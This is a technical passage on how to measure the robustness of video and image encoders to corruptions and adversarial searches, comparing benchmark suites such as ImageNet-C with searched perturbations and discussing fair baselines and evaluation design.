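A video encoder receives a sequence of frames, so a perturbation can act across frames as well as within each one. It can add the same pattern to every frame, as dirt on a lens does. It can change from frame to frame, like flicker or sensor noise. It can also change only the order or speed of the frames, as when a video call freezes and then catches up.

### Budgets for a 16-frame clip

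Let *s* with subscript *t* be the root-mean-square change to frame *t*, in brightness levels out of 255. A tester can limit every one of the *T* frames separately or limit the clip as a whole:

$$s_t\le r\ \text{ for every } t\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t^2}\ \le r$$

With 16 frames and a limit *r* of 2 levels, the two budgets allow different changes.

| Change to the clip | Per-frame budget | Whole-clip budget |
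|---|---|---|
| 2 levels in all 16 frames | Allowed | Allowed |
| 4 levels in 4 frames | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 8 levels in 1 frame | Forbidden | Allowed |

The whole-clip budget lets a search concentrate its changes on the moment that decides the answer, such as when a hand touches a cup. If the budget averages absolute rather than squared changes, a single frame can change by 32 levels. The usual per-pixel limit, such as 8/255, prevents this because it applies to every frame.

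Neither budget limits how quickly the perturbation changes between frames. If every frame receives the same pattern *δ*, the difference between neighbouring frames stays the same, except where pixel values are clamped. If the pattern alternates between +*δ* and −*δ*, each frame still changes by the same amount, but the difference between neighbouring frames changes by 2*δ*. An encoder that relies on motion may tolerate the constant pattern and fail under the alternating one. A tester who wants to exclude flicker therefore needs a separate limit on how much the perturbation changes from one frame to the next.

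Editing a video can also remove a perturbation's effect. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) studies perturbations that stop video generators from copying a clip. Perturbations optimised over a whole clip failed when the clip started at a different point or covered a different span. Perturbations optimised separately for each frame became much weaker when neighbouring frames were averaged. Averaging three frames leaves a constant pattern at full strength but cuts independent random patterns to about 58% of their original strength.

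When a perturbation changes a video's order or speed, it makes more sense to limit how far a frame may move or how long the picture may freeze than to set a pixel budget. Swapping two frames can alter thousands of pixels without adding anything new to the clip. These perturbations can also change the correct answer. For example, a clip of someone opening a fridge shows the fridge closing when it runs backwards.

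### Fixed video suites since 2021

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adapted the ImageNet-C approach to video. Yi and colleagues applied twelve corruptions at five severities to parts of the Kinetics and Something-Something v2 (SSv2) datasets to make Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C. Six corruptions, including fog and shot noise, act on each frame separately. The other six depend on several frames: motion blur, two kinds of video compression, bit errors, lost packets and a changed frame rate. They tested more than 60 models and reported retention, the accuracy on corrupted clips divided by the accuracy on clean ones.

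In the main comparison on Mini Kinetics-C, corruptions that span several frames reduced accuracy less on average than single-frame corruptions did for all eight networks. TimeSformer, the most accurate of the eight, scored 82.2% on clean clips, and averaged 74.7% under the multi-frame corruptions and 68.2% under the single-frame ones. Changing the frame rate lowered each network's accuracy by less than two points. Kinetics actions are often recognisable from the objects and background alone, so this does not show that the networks handled temporal information well. Recognising actions in SSv2 depends much more on motion.

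*Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (2022) extended the method to 90 perturbations on four datasets and added UCF101-DS, a set of videos with real changes of conditions. Newer suites mostly target systems larger than an encoder:

- *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025) corrupts picture and sound together, with 15 corruptions at five severities, for audio-visual recognition models.
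- *On the Robustness of Temporal Vision-Language Models for Surgical Endoscopy Videos* (2026) introduces Endo-C6, which sorts six corruptions by where they arise and how they evolve over time.
- *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) applies twelve corruptions to videos for question-answering models. Glass occlusion caused the largest drop in all 23 open models, and defocus came second in 22.

Many test suites still treat video frames as separate images. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) criticises earlier work for corrupting each frame separately and neglecting the links between frames. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (2026) applies weather, lighting, occlusion and camera-motion effects coherently across frames, and also shuffles the frames, but it uses these changes for training.

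### Five encoders on kitchen videos

The most detailed recent test of frozen video encoders is *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026), which uses corruptions from ImageNet-C to compare five encoders of about 300 million parameters each. Meta's V-JEPA 1, 2 and 2.1 were trained to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of a clip. VideoMAEv2 was trained to reconstruct hidden pixels, and Google's VideoPrism was trained on video paired with text, combined with masked prediction.

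The main tests used SSv2, and most were repeated on EGTEA Gaze+, a set of kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint. For EGTEA Gaze+, each encoder had the same kind of attentive probe, a small network that uses attention to read the encoder's output. The probes were trained on 8,299 clips and tested on 1,653 clips showing 106 actions. The six corruptions were motion blur, snow, pixelation, impulse noise, brightness and elastic distortion, which stretches and bends the image. Each was applied at severities 1, 3 and 5 on the ImageNet-C scale.

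The accuracy under elastic distortion below is derived from the two retention columns, assuming that every corruption has equal weight.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy (%) | Retention, all six | Retention without elastic | Accuracy under elastic (%) | Cosine similarity, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2 | 0.872 | 0.972 | 29 | 0.944 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.7 | 0.857 | 0.939 | 33 | 0.934 |
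| V-JEPA 1 | 64.3 | 0.874 | 0.931 | 38 | 0.941 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 54.0 | 0.810 | 0.902 | 19 | 0.822 |
| VideoPrism | 34.1 | 0.663 | 0.704 | 16 | 0.994 |

Across all six corruptions, V-JEPA 1 has the highest retention, though its lead of 0.002 over V-JEPA 2.1 is too small to matter. Without elastic distortion, V-JEPA 1 drops to third, and the ranking matches the one on clean clips. V-JEPA 2.1 would still be the better choice for these six corruptions, since it averages 69% accuracy on the corrupted clips, compared with 56% for V-JEPA 1.

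Alrasheed and colleagues report results with and without elastic distortion. They justify leaving it out by arguing that it brings every encoder's accuracy close to the minimum, so the strongest encoders lose the most. The derived accuracies don't support this, because V-JEPA 1 does best under elastic distortion in absolute as well as relative terms, at about 38% against 29% for V-JEPA 2.1. Leaving the distortion out therefore hides an apparent weakness of the newer model. The cause of this weakness is unclear, because the encoders also differ in image size and clip length. Replications should record whether all frames share one random distortion, because bending each frame differently makes objects wobble, which disturbs motion as well as shape.

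### VideoPrism's cosine of 0.994

VideoPrism has the highest cosine similarity between its embeddings of clean and corrupted clips, 0.994, but keeps the smallest share of its clean accuracy, 66.3%, falling from 34.1% to about 22.6%. VideoMAEv2 has the lowest cosine similarity, 0.822, but keeps 81% of its accuracy. Ranking the encoders' robustness by cosine similarity would therefore put the one that lost the largest share of its accuracy first.

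A component shared by all embeddings can keep cosine similarity high, and tests on SSv2 suggest that VideoPrism has a large one. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced whole clips with pure noise, the cosine similarity between VideoPrism's embeddings of the original and the noise stayed above 0.77, whereas VideoMAEv2's fell almost to zero. The useful range for VideoPrism is therefore roughly 0.77 to 1, so 0.994 indicates less similarity than it appears to. Even within that range, a drop from 1 to 0.994 is small, so the shared component may not fully explain the high similarity.

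The cosine measurement may also contribute, because it averages each encoder's output vectors before comparing them. An attentive probe can read the vectors individually, so changes that cancel out in the average could still mislead the probe.

VideoPrism's low accuracy on unperturbed videos is another reason for caution. It scored 29.9% on SSv2, while V-JEPA 1 scored 70.3%. Alrasheed and colleagues could check only V-JEPA 1's score against a published result, which was close at 69.5%, so an error in how they prepared VideoPrism's input remains possible. The result is good evidence that cosine similarity alone can't rank encoders, but weaker evidence that VideoPrism is fragile.

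Blanking out half of the blocks that make up a clip, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, also produced the mismatch. On EGTEA, VideoPrism's cosine similarity was 0.976 but its accuracy was 4.2%, while V-JEPA 2.1 still classified 61.1% of the clips correctly.

### Frozen, shuffled and reversed clips

Alrasheed and colleagues also tested disruptions in time by freezing the picture for 2, 6 or 10 frames of a 16-frame clip (12.5%, 37.5% or 62.5%). Averaged over the three lengths, retention on EGTEA ranged only from 0.817 for VideoMAEv2 to 0.886 for V-JEPA 2.1. Retention varied far more across encoders when blocks were blanked out, from 0.300 to 0.859.

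The SSv2 tests reordered frames in three ways: shuffling all frames at random, shuffling whole segments, and interleaving frames from different parts of the clip. Shuffling segments had little effect on any of the encoders, but interleaving greatly reduced VideoMAEv2's accuracy and cosine similarity.

Reversal has to be judged differently from other perturbations, because an encoder that registers the direction of time should respond to it. On EGTEA, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a clip and its reversal was 0.37 to 0.48 for the V-JEPA encoders, 0.57 for VideoMAEv2 and 0.85 for VideoPrism. When reversal changed the predicted action, the new prediction was an opposite action in 77% to 81% of cases for V-JEPA, 61% for VideoMAEv2 and 43% for VideoPrism. A search for the perturbations that move embeddings furthest would count V-JEPA's response as a severe failure, although much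 of it is correct.

An encoder that retains most of its classification accuracy may still fail when a robot uses it. Alrasheed and colleagues connected four of the encoders to identical planning systems for a simulated robot arm. With clean images, V-JEPA 2.1 and V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 98% and 97% of episodes. Under heavy noise, snow or blanked-out blocks, their average success rates fell to 46% and 22%. VideoPrism averaged 7% and VideoMAEv2 less than 1%.

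### Prediction and reconstruction in matched encoders

Alrasheed and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's advantage to its training objective of predicting embeddings instead of pixels, but acknowledge that the public encoders differ in other ways. V-JEPA 1 was trained on about 2 million clips and V-JEPA 2 on 22 million, yet their SSv2 accuracies were almost equal, so the quantity of data alone probably does not explain the advantage. Image size, clip length and the choice of training videos could still explain it.

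*Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (Kosova and Croce, 2026) removed most of these differences by training its own two encoders. Both had the same design and 4.9 million parameters, and both were trained on the same 300,000 clips of a simulated walking figure, each with eight frames of 84 by 84 pixels. One learned to reconstruct pixels, and the other used V-JEPA's objective. Both encoders rounded each output vector to one of 91,125 codes.

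The experiment added Gaussian noise of increasing strength and measured how many codes changed, how far the changed codes moved, and how much less accurately a linear probe estimated the figure's posture and speed. All three effects were smaller for the predictive encoder.

The predictive encoder's score dropped less under noise, but the encoder also retained less information about the figure's physical state. On clean clips, the probe explained only 47% of the variation in that state from the predictive encoder, compared with 78% from the reconstructive one. A lower starting score has less room to fall, which is also a problem with relative mCE. The smaller drop therefore does not show that the predictive encoder gives better readings under noise.

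Kosova and Croce also measured how much the embedding of two frames depends on the frames before them. They encoded the same two frames after different openings and divided the resulting shift in the embedding by the usual difference between neighbouring pairs of frames. The ratio was 0.84 to 0.91 for the predictive encoder and 0.04 to 0.11 for the reconstructive one. Damage to an early frame could therefore affect the predictive encoder's embeddings of later, intact frames. Perturbing only the first two frames would isolate this effect, unlike adding Gaussian noise to the input frames. The study covers one small simulated world, so it supports the explanation based on training objectives but doesn't establish that it holds for encoders the size of V-JEPA 2.

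### Searches aimed at video encoders

Searches against video encoders do exist, though the recent ones mostly change pixels. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, attacked systems built on VideoMAE, the predecessor of VideoMAEv2, using only the public encoder and no labels. Their method, TVA, changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. It combines displacement with a contrastive loss, which compares clean and perturbed frames, and a term that makes neighbouring perturbed frames dissimilar:

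$$L_{\text{time}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(1-\cos(z'_t,\,z'_{t+1})\Big)$$

where *z′* with subscript *t* is the embedding of perturbed frame *t*. They tested four systems that find when actions begin and end in long videos. On clean videos, each system had a mean average precision of about 50%. The table gives the average after the attack, using their stronger variant.

| What the search pursued | Mean average precision after the attack (%) |
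|---|---|
| Displacement | 9.93 |
| Displacement and time term | 9.07 |
| Displacement and contrastive loss | 1.42 |
| All three | 1.23 |

Nearly all of the video attack's strength comes from moving frame embeddings, much as in an image attack. Its time term adds less than one point of damage. AdaTAD, one of the four systems, fell from 53.2% to 4.1% even though it had fine-tuned the encoder.

*Across Viewpoints and Time* (Xia, Ding et al., 2026) searches for a single printable texture that would mislead an encoder when attached to an object. Its method, TARA, tracks the object's surface through each training clip and redraws the same texture in every frame with the correct position, size, angle and occlusion. The table gives attack success rates on clips not used in the search, with two textures that did not come from the search as controls.

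| Encoder and task | Black (%) | Random (%) | Searched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (large), predicting the next action | 3.3 | 4.7 | 26.1 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (base), predicting the next action | 5.0 | 5.5 | 67.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 (large), recognising actions | 5.6 | 4.9 | 34.7 |
| InternVideo2, recognising actions | 2.9 | 0.3 | 25.7 |
| VideoMAE (base), recognising actions | 10.8 | 1.8 | 17.7 |

The controls show that simply covering part of the scene explains little of the damage to V-JEPA but possibly more than half of the damage to VideoMAE. The large gap between V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 may be due to differences in encoder size as well as version.

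When Xia and colleagues optimised the texture at a fixed position in the centre of the frame, its average success rate in the action-prediction tests was 6.6%, barely above the 5.4% for a random texture. Moving the texture along the object's path during optimisation raised this to 41.1%. They also printed textures and filmed them on real objects. V-JEPA 2 failed on 32.1% of these clips when predicting actions and 28.2% when recognising them. This is stronger evidence of a practical weakness than a pixel attack provides, although somebody would have to place the texture on the object deliberately.

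*CAVALRY-V* (2025) trains a generator to perturb videos and measures whether the perturbations follow the motion in the clip, but it targets complete multimodal language models rather than self-supervised encoders.

A brief literature search found no study that searched over frame order, playback speed or the timing of a freeze to make V-JEPA, VideoMAEv2 or VideoPrism fail. Some of these perturbations have few enough variants to test them all. V-JEPA 1 reads 16 frames, so there are 120 ways to freeze one continuous stretch after the first frame, or 54 if the freeze lasts at most four frames. Testing all 120 on the EGTEA evaluation clips would take about 198,000 passes through the encoder, roughly four times as many as Alrasheed and colleagues ran for their corruptions, occlusions and reversal. Flicker has a larger but still manageable search space, with 48 free parameters if each colour channel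 in each frame gets one brightness offset. The search would produce a pattern of light over time that an engineer could reproduce with a lamp.

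## How to compare a search with ImageNet-C fairly

A search tries many changes on each image and reports the most harmful one, while ImageNet-C reports an average over 75 conditions. The search will therefore usually show higher error, even if it has learned nothing about the encoder. A fair comparison has to remove this advantage before testing whether the search found something new.

### The selection effect

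Suppose an encoder fails on a share *p* of random perturbations and the draws are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* draws causes a failure is

$$P(\text{at least one failure})=1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* at 20% and ten draws, this is 89%. An average error of 20% and a maximum error of 89% can therefore describe the same encoder under the same perturbations. ImageNet-C has 75 conditions, and with that many draws, an encoder that fails on 1% of draws would fail at least once on 53% of images.

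Real draws aren't independent, because some images are hard under almost any change and others are easy. If 20% of the images failed under every perturbation and the rest under none, ten draws would still find failures on only 20%. The true share lies between 20% and 89%, and a tester has to measure it.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) made such a measurement in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size, choosing the rotation and shift for each image in several ways. The classifiers were ResNets with ordinary training.

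| How they chose the change | Tries per image | ImageNet accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 76.0 | 92.6 |
| One random draw | 1 | 63.4 | 60.9 |
| Worst of ten random draws | 10 | 47.8 | 20.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 200 steps | 63.1 | 62.7 |
| Grid of all combinations | 775 | 31.4 | 2.8 |

If the ten draws had been independent, ImageNet accuracy would have fallen to about 12%. It fell to 47.8%, so selection lowered accuracy by 15.6 points, much less than the formula predicts. The full grid lowered accuracy by 32 points compared with a single random draw, and about half of that drop came simply from trying ten times.

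Gradient ascent took 200 steps and did no better than one random draw. Anyone who compared it only with the unchanged images would have credited the gradients with a 13-point drop that a single random draw also produces. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks, where a gradient search gets stuck. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that a grid search finds the most failures for changes in angle and shift. Pixel searches don't get stuck this way, but a search over lens coefficients or camera angles might.

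### Five baselines

Each of the following baselines rules out a different explanation for a search's high error.

| Baseline | What a search rules out by doing more damage |
|---|---|
| Mean over ImageNet-C | Only that the search is weaker than a typical condition on the list |
| Single worst condition over all images | That one known corruption, used on every image, does as much harm |
| Worst of the 75 conditions for each image | That choosing separately for each image from a fixed list is enough |
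| Random draws from the search's own space, with equal model evaluations | That the space or the number of tries did the work, not the search's guidance |
| Enlarged fixed suite | That ImageNet-C is merely too short a list |

For any encoder, the first three are in a fixed order. With *ℓ* equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and *m* conditions *c*,

$$\frac1m\sum_{c}\mathbb E_x[\ell_c(x)]\ \le\ \max_c\,\mathbb E_x[\ell_c(x)]\ \le\ \mathbb E_x\Big[\max_c\,\ell_c(x)\Big]$$

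The fair comparison for a universal perturbation is the error under the single worst ImageNet-C condition. A search that picks a new change for each image should instead be compared with the error from choosing the worst of the 75 conditions for each image. For ResNet-50, that error is at least 77%, because impulse noise alone gives 77%. A per-image search that reached 75% error would therefore exceed the 61% average but still cause fewer errors than choosing the worst existing condition for each image.

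The first baseline should be the plain average error because, unlike mCE and relative mCE, it is in the same units as a search's failure rate. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) defines all three metrics.

Research on adversarial training already reports average and worst-case results separately. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tests defences against nine types of attack at 20 strengths and keeps separate leaderboards for the average and worst cases. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, and reports that score alongside the average over perturbation types. For an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, the average was 7.0% and the stricter score was zero.

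The random baseline is called "worst-of-*k*". *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) explains that it moves from a single random choice towards a grid search as *k* grows. A fair *k* gives the baseline as much computation as the search, measured in passes through the encoder. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so a gradient step takes about as much as three forward passes, and a 50-step search should be compared with the worst of 150 random draws.

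A larger fixed suite of corruptions can be a strong baseline for a search. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine vision-language models on images altered by 49 kinds of change in 133 settings. On MMBench, a set of questions about images, the average drop in accuracy over all settings works out at 1.7 to 3.5 points, depending on the model. The worst single setting lowered each model's accuracy by 26 to 34 points. These larger drops come from testing a longer list of changes and taking the maximum drop instead of the mean, without any search. Enlarging the image, which is not an ImageNet-C corruption, was among the most harmful changes, and turning the image upside down did more damage than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions at their highest severity.

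The worst result among many settings also partly reflects chance. On a second, harder set of 532 questions, the worst setting lowered two of the models' scores by only 5.6 points. If a harmless setting still flipped 15% of the answers, as often from wrong to right as the reverse, its measured effect would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The largest of 133 such effects would average around 4.4 points if they were independent, so chance could account for most of the 5.6-point drop. Choosing the worst setting on one half of the images and measuring its effect on the other half corrects for this.

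The comparison should also count failures that ImageNet-C reveals and the search misses. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that training on pixel attacks or Gaussian noise made classifiers significantly worse under severe fog and contrast changes. A tester who ran only pixel searches on those classifiers would have seen an improvement.

### Equal strength and equal image files

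A search allowed to use stronger changes than ImageNet-C will cause more errors for that reason alone. The suite's severity numbers don't measure strength. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, darkening at its highest severity lowered the models' scores by 1.6 points on average, while frosted-glass blur at its lowest severity lowered them by 8.1.

One option is to match strength by perceptual distance, for example with the damage value based on Visual Information Fidelity, provided that the changes aren't geometric. The other is to match it by human accuracy. The tester shows people images under each condition for a short, fixed time, then compares the encoder's error only between conditions that people find equally hard. Doing this for 75 conditions is expensive, but Shen and colleagues point out that some corruptions affect people alike, so the tester can measure one corruption from such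 a group instead of all of them.

People may notice a change to an image and still recognise the object, so noticing and recognition are separate things to measure. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey on noticing. Each participant judged 50 images, which were ten bird photographs shown unchanged and attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Since 40 of the 50 were attacked, someone who always answered "perturbed" would be right 80% of the time, so anyone reusing the design should also report false alarms on the clean images. Noticing is a suitable measure when an attacker wants to stay hidden, but recognition is better for fog or a bad lens, whose effects everyone can see.

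Saving images as JPEGs can add to the damage from a corruption, which is easy to overlook. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* found the released ImageNet-C files significantly harder than the same corruptions applied in memory, without JPEG compression. If a search feeds its images straight to the encoder, only the ImageNet-C images have this extra damage. Both sets of images should go through the same resizing and compression.

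### Human checks on the label

A misclassification counts against the encoder only if the image still matches its label. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, sort misclassified test images into three kinds. If a handwritten 9 still looks like a 9, the failure is real. If it now looks like another digit, the image is valid but the label is wrong. If it no longer looks like any digit, the image is invalid. They note that existing test generators often assume the original label still applies, and they recruited 364 people to check.

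Automatic filters are cheaper than human raters but also need checking. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) has pairs of people judge the same images as the filter and treats their verdict as the truth. The most damaging error for a comparison is when the filter accepts an image that people reject, because that image becomes a false discovery. If the encoder fails on 50% of the images a search produces and people reject two fifths of those failures, the failure rate to report is 30%.

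The suite's images need the same check, because corruption at severity 5 can hide the object, as *SwordBench* warned. Checking only the search's images would bias the comparison against the search.

### New images, repeated runs and the training bill

The tester should run the search on one set of images, freeze what it finds, and report the damage on another set. This is straightforward for a universal perturbation, a lens setting or a trained generator. A per-image pixel search makes a separate perturbation for each image, so it has nothing to carry over to the second set. Its result shows how easily the encoder can be attacked but can't establish a failure mode.

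Searches start from random points, so their results vary between runs. Reporting only the best run reintroduces the selection effect in another form. If the failure rate has a standard deviation of three points across runs, the best of five runs will be about 3.5 points above the average by chance. Researchers should report the average and spread across runs, and run the random baseline as many times as the search.

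Training costs belong in the budget too. The figures below are for 50,000 images, with a backward pass counted as two forward passes.

| Method | Forward-pass equivalents per image |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, all 75 conditions | 75 |
| Gradient search, 50 steps | 150 |
| Generator trained for ten rounds, then used once | 31 |
| Five such generators from different random starts | 155 |

A single generator requires less encoder computation than ImageNet-C, and its random baseline gets only 31 draws per image. That advantage disappears if the tester trains five generators to guard against collapse, or discards several failed attempts. The table also leaves out the generator's own computation. Maryam and colleagues found that simple generators were enough for handwritten digits, but that ImageNet required diffusion models, which take far more resources to train.

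### A working definition of a missed failure mode

A higher failure rate than every baseline would still not say what ImageNet-C had missed. For that, a tester needs a named change *q*, such as "0.3 wavelengths of coma", and a set of new images that the encoder classifies correctly when they are clean. Let *F(q)* be the share of these on which the encoder fails under *q*, and *H(q)* the share that people still recognise. For a suite condition *c*, let *O(q, c)* be the share of *q*'s failures on which the encoder also fails under *c*. Then *q* is a missed failure mode if

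$$F(q)\ge a,\qquad H(q)\ge h,\qquad \max_{c:\,|H(c)-H(q)|\le\eta} O(q,c)<o$$

In words, the failure recurs on new images, people still recognise the content, and no suite condition of comparable strength predicts it. The tester should use judgement to set the four thresholds before looking at the results. Reasonable values might be 10% for *a*, 90% for *h*, three points for *η* and 50% for *o*.

The third condition has to limit strength, because otherwise a corruption heavy enough to make the encoder fail on every image would count as predicting every failure that a search could find. The overlap *O* also reflects differences in failure rate, because it can't exceed *F(c)/F(q)*. For example, if a search's change makes the encoder fail on 30% of images and every comparable corruption makes it fail on at most 10%, no overlap can be above a third.

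The following results are invented to illustrate the definition. A search proposed four changes, and the tester tried each on 1,000 new images.

| Change | Failures on search images (%) | Failures on new images (%) | Human accuracy (%) | Best suite predictor of equal strength | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pixel pattern | 99 | 3 | 98 | Brightness, severity 1 | 30 |
| Bright haze from a lamp | 64 | 58 | 41 | Fog, severity 5 | 88 |
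| Coma | 46 | 31 | 94 | Motion blur, severity 2 | 81 |
| Striped shadow, as from a window blind | 38 | 27 | 95 | Contrast, severity 3 | 22 |

The pixel pattern does not recur, and the haze hides the object from people as well. Coma is a real failure mode, but mild motion blur already exposes 81% of the same failures, so ImageNet-C did not miss it. Only the striped shadow meets all three conditions. People failed to recognise 5% of the shadowed images, so even if the encoder failed on all of those, 22 of its 27 points would come from images people can recognise.

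Suppose that random shadows, with the same number of model evaluations, cause failures on 24% of the new images. The striped shadow still counts as a missed failure mode, because the definition concerns what ImageNet-C leaves out. But the search's guidance added at most three points, which may be chance, and most of the credit belongs to the decision to include shadows. If an enlarged suite contained a shadow corruption with an overlap of 80%, the finding would be a reason to switch to that suite rather than to run a search. The tester would still have to confirm the pattern with freshly made shadows before calling it a named failure mode, as with any description that comes out of a search.

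### Ranking images for physical tests

The definition identifies gaps in the suite, but a gap matters in practice only if it helps someone find failures on real photographs. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary corruptions help in this way. In its scenario, a team can photograph only a fifth of its test images under new camera settings and wants to choose the images most likely to fail.

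They used 44 classifiers, including ones built on DINOv2, DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, and the 1,000 source images of ImageNet-ES and its printed successor. Existing photographs of these images cover 54 combinations of lighting and camera settings for pictures on a screen and 162 for printed pictures. The procedure for each classifier was as follows:

1. Keep the images that it classifies correctly when they are clean.
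2. Apply nine ImageNet-C corruptions at severities 2 and 4 to each image, 18 versions in all.
3. Average the probability that the classifier gives the correct category over the 18 versions.
4. Rank the images from the lowest average to the highest and select the first 20%.
5. Count the share of all failures on real photographs that fall within the selected images.

With *M* for the probability of the correct category, the score of image *i* is

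$$U_i=\frac1{18}\sum_{c=1}^{18}M_{i,c}$$

The table gives results for mild conditions, where the classifiers averaged at least 40% accuracy on a separate half of the images. "Clean confidence" ranks images by the probability on the unchanged image. The 18 natural changes are flips, small shifts, small rotations, zooms and slight tonal changes. The last row shows the most failures that a perfect ranking could find in 20% of the images, which can't be all of them if more than 20% fail.

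| How images were ranked | Screen failures found (%) | Print failures found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 20 |
| Clean confidence | 58 | 36 |
| Average over 18 natural changes | 60 | 37 |
| Average over 18 corruptions | 67 | 45 |
| Perfect ranking | 88 | 64 |

Suppose a classifier gets 450 images right but gets 36% of them wrong once they are printed and photographed, the average for mild print conditions. If the team photographs 90 of the images, choosing them at random would catch about 32 of the 162 failures, choosing by clean confidence would catch about 58, and choosing by the corruption ranking would catch about 73. The corruption ranking beat clean confidence for all 44 classifiers on both kinds of photograph.

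To check whether the score only reflected how difficult a class is, Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of another image from the same class. The chance of ranking a failing screen photograph as riskier than a successful one then fell from about 85% to 55%, where 50% is guessing, so the score also reflects the particular image.

However, they did not match the strength of the two sets of changes. The classifiers got 2% of the natural versions wrong, 6% of the versions at severity 2 and 14% at severity 4. The corruptions may have done better because they were harsher, rather than because of their type. The severity-4 versions alone did about as well as all 18 on screen photographs and slightly better on prints, which fits that explanation.

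The ranking was close to guessing under the most extreme print settings, where almost everything fails. The 20% budget doesn't include the 18 extra passes per image, although six randomly chosen corruptions kept 81% of the gain over clean confidence on screens and 92% on prints. Wei and colleagues first explored the scores on the same images they report results on, but the gain held when they swapped the two halves of the image pool. No one has checked the photographs yet, so some failures may be on pictures that nobody could recognise.

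### The same test with searched perturbations

A search could replace the corruptions in this design. The tester would run the search on half of the images, fix 18 of its findings, such as lens settings or lighting patterns, and then test the encoder on the other half with those findings applied. The experiment would need computing time but no new photographs.

The tester should compare the search with three rankings, each using 18 passes per image: the corruptions, the natural changes, and random draws from the search's own space. To make the sets equally strong, the tester would adjust each one until the classifier gets the same share of the altered images wrong, perhaps 10%. The tester also needs to set a minimum worthwhile gain beforehand, as Wei and colleagues did when they chose three percentage points for the comparison with natural changes.

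If the searched perturbations found clearly more failures than the corruptions did, they would carry information about real cameras that ImageNet-C lacks. If they found more failures than the corruptions but only as many as the random draws, the improvement would come from the search space rather than the search itself. If they only matched the corruptions, the search wouldn't help to choose photographs, though it might still have produced a better description of why they fail.

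Combining searched perturbations with ImageNet-C corruptions would test whether they complement each other. On screen photographs, the nine severity-4 corruptions found 66.9% of failures and all 18 found 67.2%, so the nine severity-2 corruptions added almost nothing. Nine searched perturbations could replace them, keeping the total at 18, and almost any gain would be due to the searched perturbations. There is room for a gain, because a perfect ranking would find about 20 percentage points more of the failures than the corruptions do on both kinds of photograph.

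Ranking images can't reveal a fault that affects every image equally, such as one a badly made lens might cause, but the tester can rank camera settings instead. The search would pick 32 of the 162 print settings, and the tester would compare the failures under those settings with those under 32 chosen by the suite and 32 chosen at random.

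## Whether searches and fixed suites agree about models

A team choosing between encoders mainly needs to know how they rank. If ImageNet-C ranks them in the same order as a search would, the team can skip the search, even though the search would find more errors in every encoder. If the rankings differ, each test measures something the other misses.

There are three competing views on how a model's robustness to a fixed suite relates to its robustness to searches. On the proxy view, a fixed suite is good enough for choosing a model, because models that handle its corruptions also withstand searches. On the separate-properties view, a model can have either kind of robustness without the other. On the shared-errors view, every model has one set of images it gets wrong, which random corruptions occasionally produce and searches are designed to find.

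Two kinds of evidence bear on these views, and they can support different conclusions. One comes from comparing how existing models rank on both tests, and the other from training a model to do better on one test and checking whether it also improves on the other. Two robustness scores can rise together across models even if training for one doesn't improve the other, just as taller people usually weigh more even though gaining weight doesn't make them taller.

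### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued for the shared-errors view in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* makes a classifier fail on a share *μ* of noisy copies of an image. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and *d* is its distance from the clean image, then

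$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% puts the boundary at 2.33*σ*. The noise itself travels much further. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values, its typical length is 388*σ*, about 167 times the distance to the boundary. If the noise changes each value by about 20 brightness levels, a change averaging 0.12 levels in the right direction is enough to cause an error.

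The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to error regions of any shape, so it covers real boundaries, which are not flat. If *μ* is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*) of an error. A classifier that makes measurable errors in noise must therefore have errors very close to typical noisy images.

By this argument, a noise test and a pixel search should rank models alike, because a lower error rate in noise (*μ*) means a larger distance to the nearest error (*d*). This relation is exact only for flat boundaries. For other shapes, the theorem gives only a maximum for *d*, so two models with the same *μ* can have different values of *d*.

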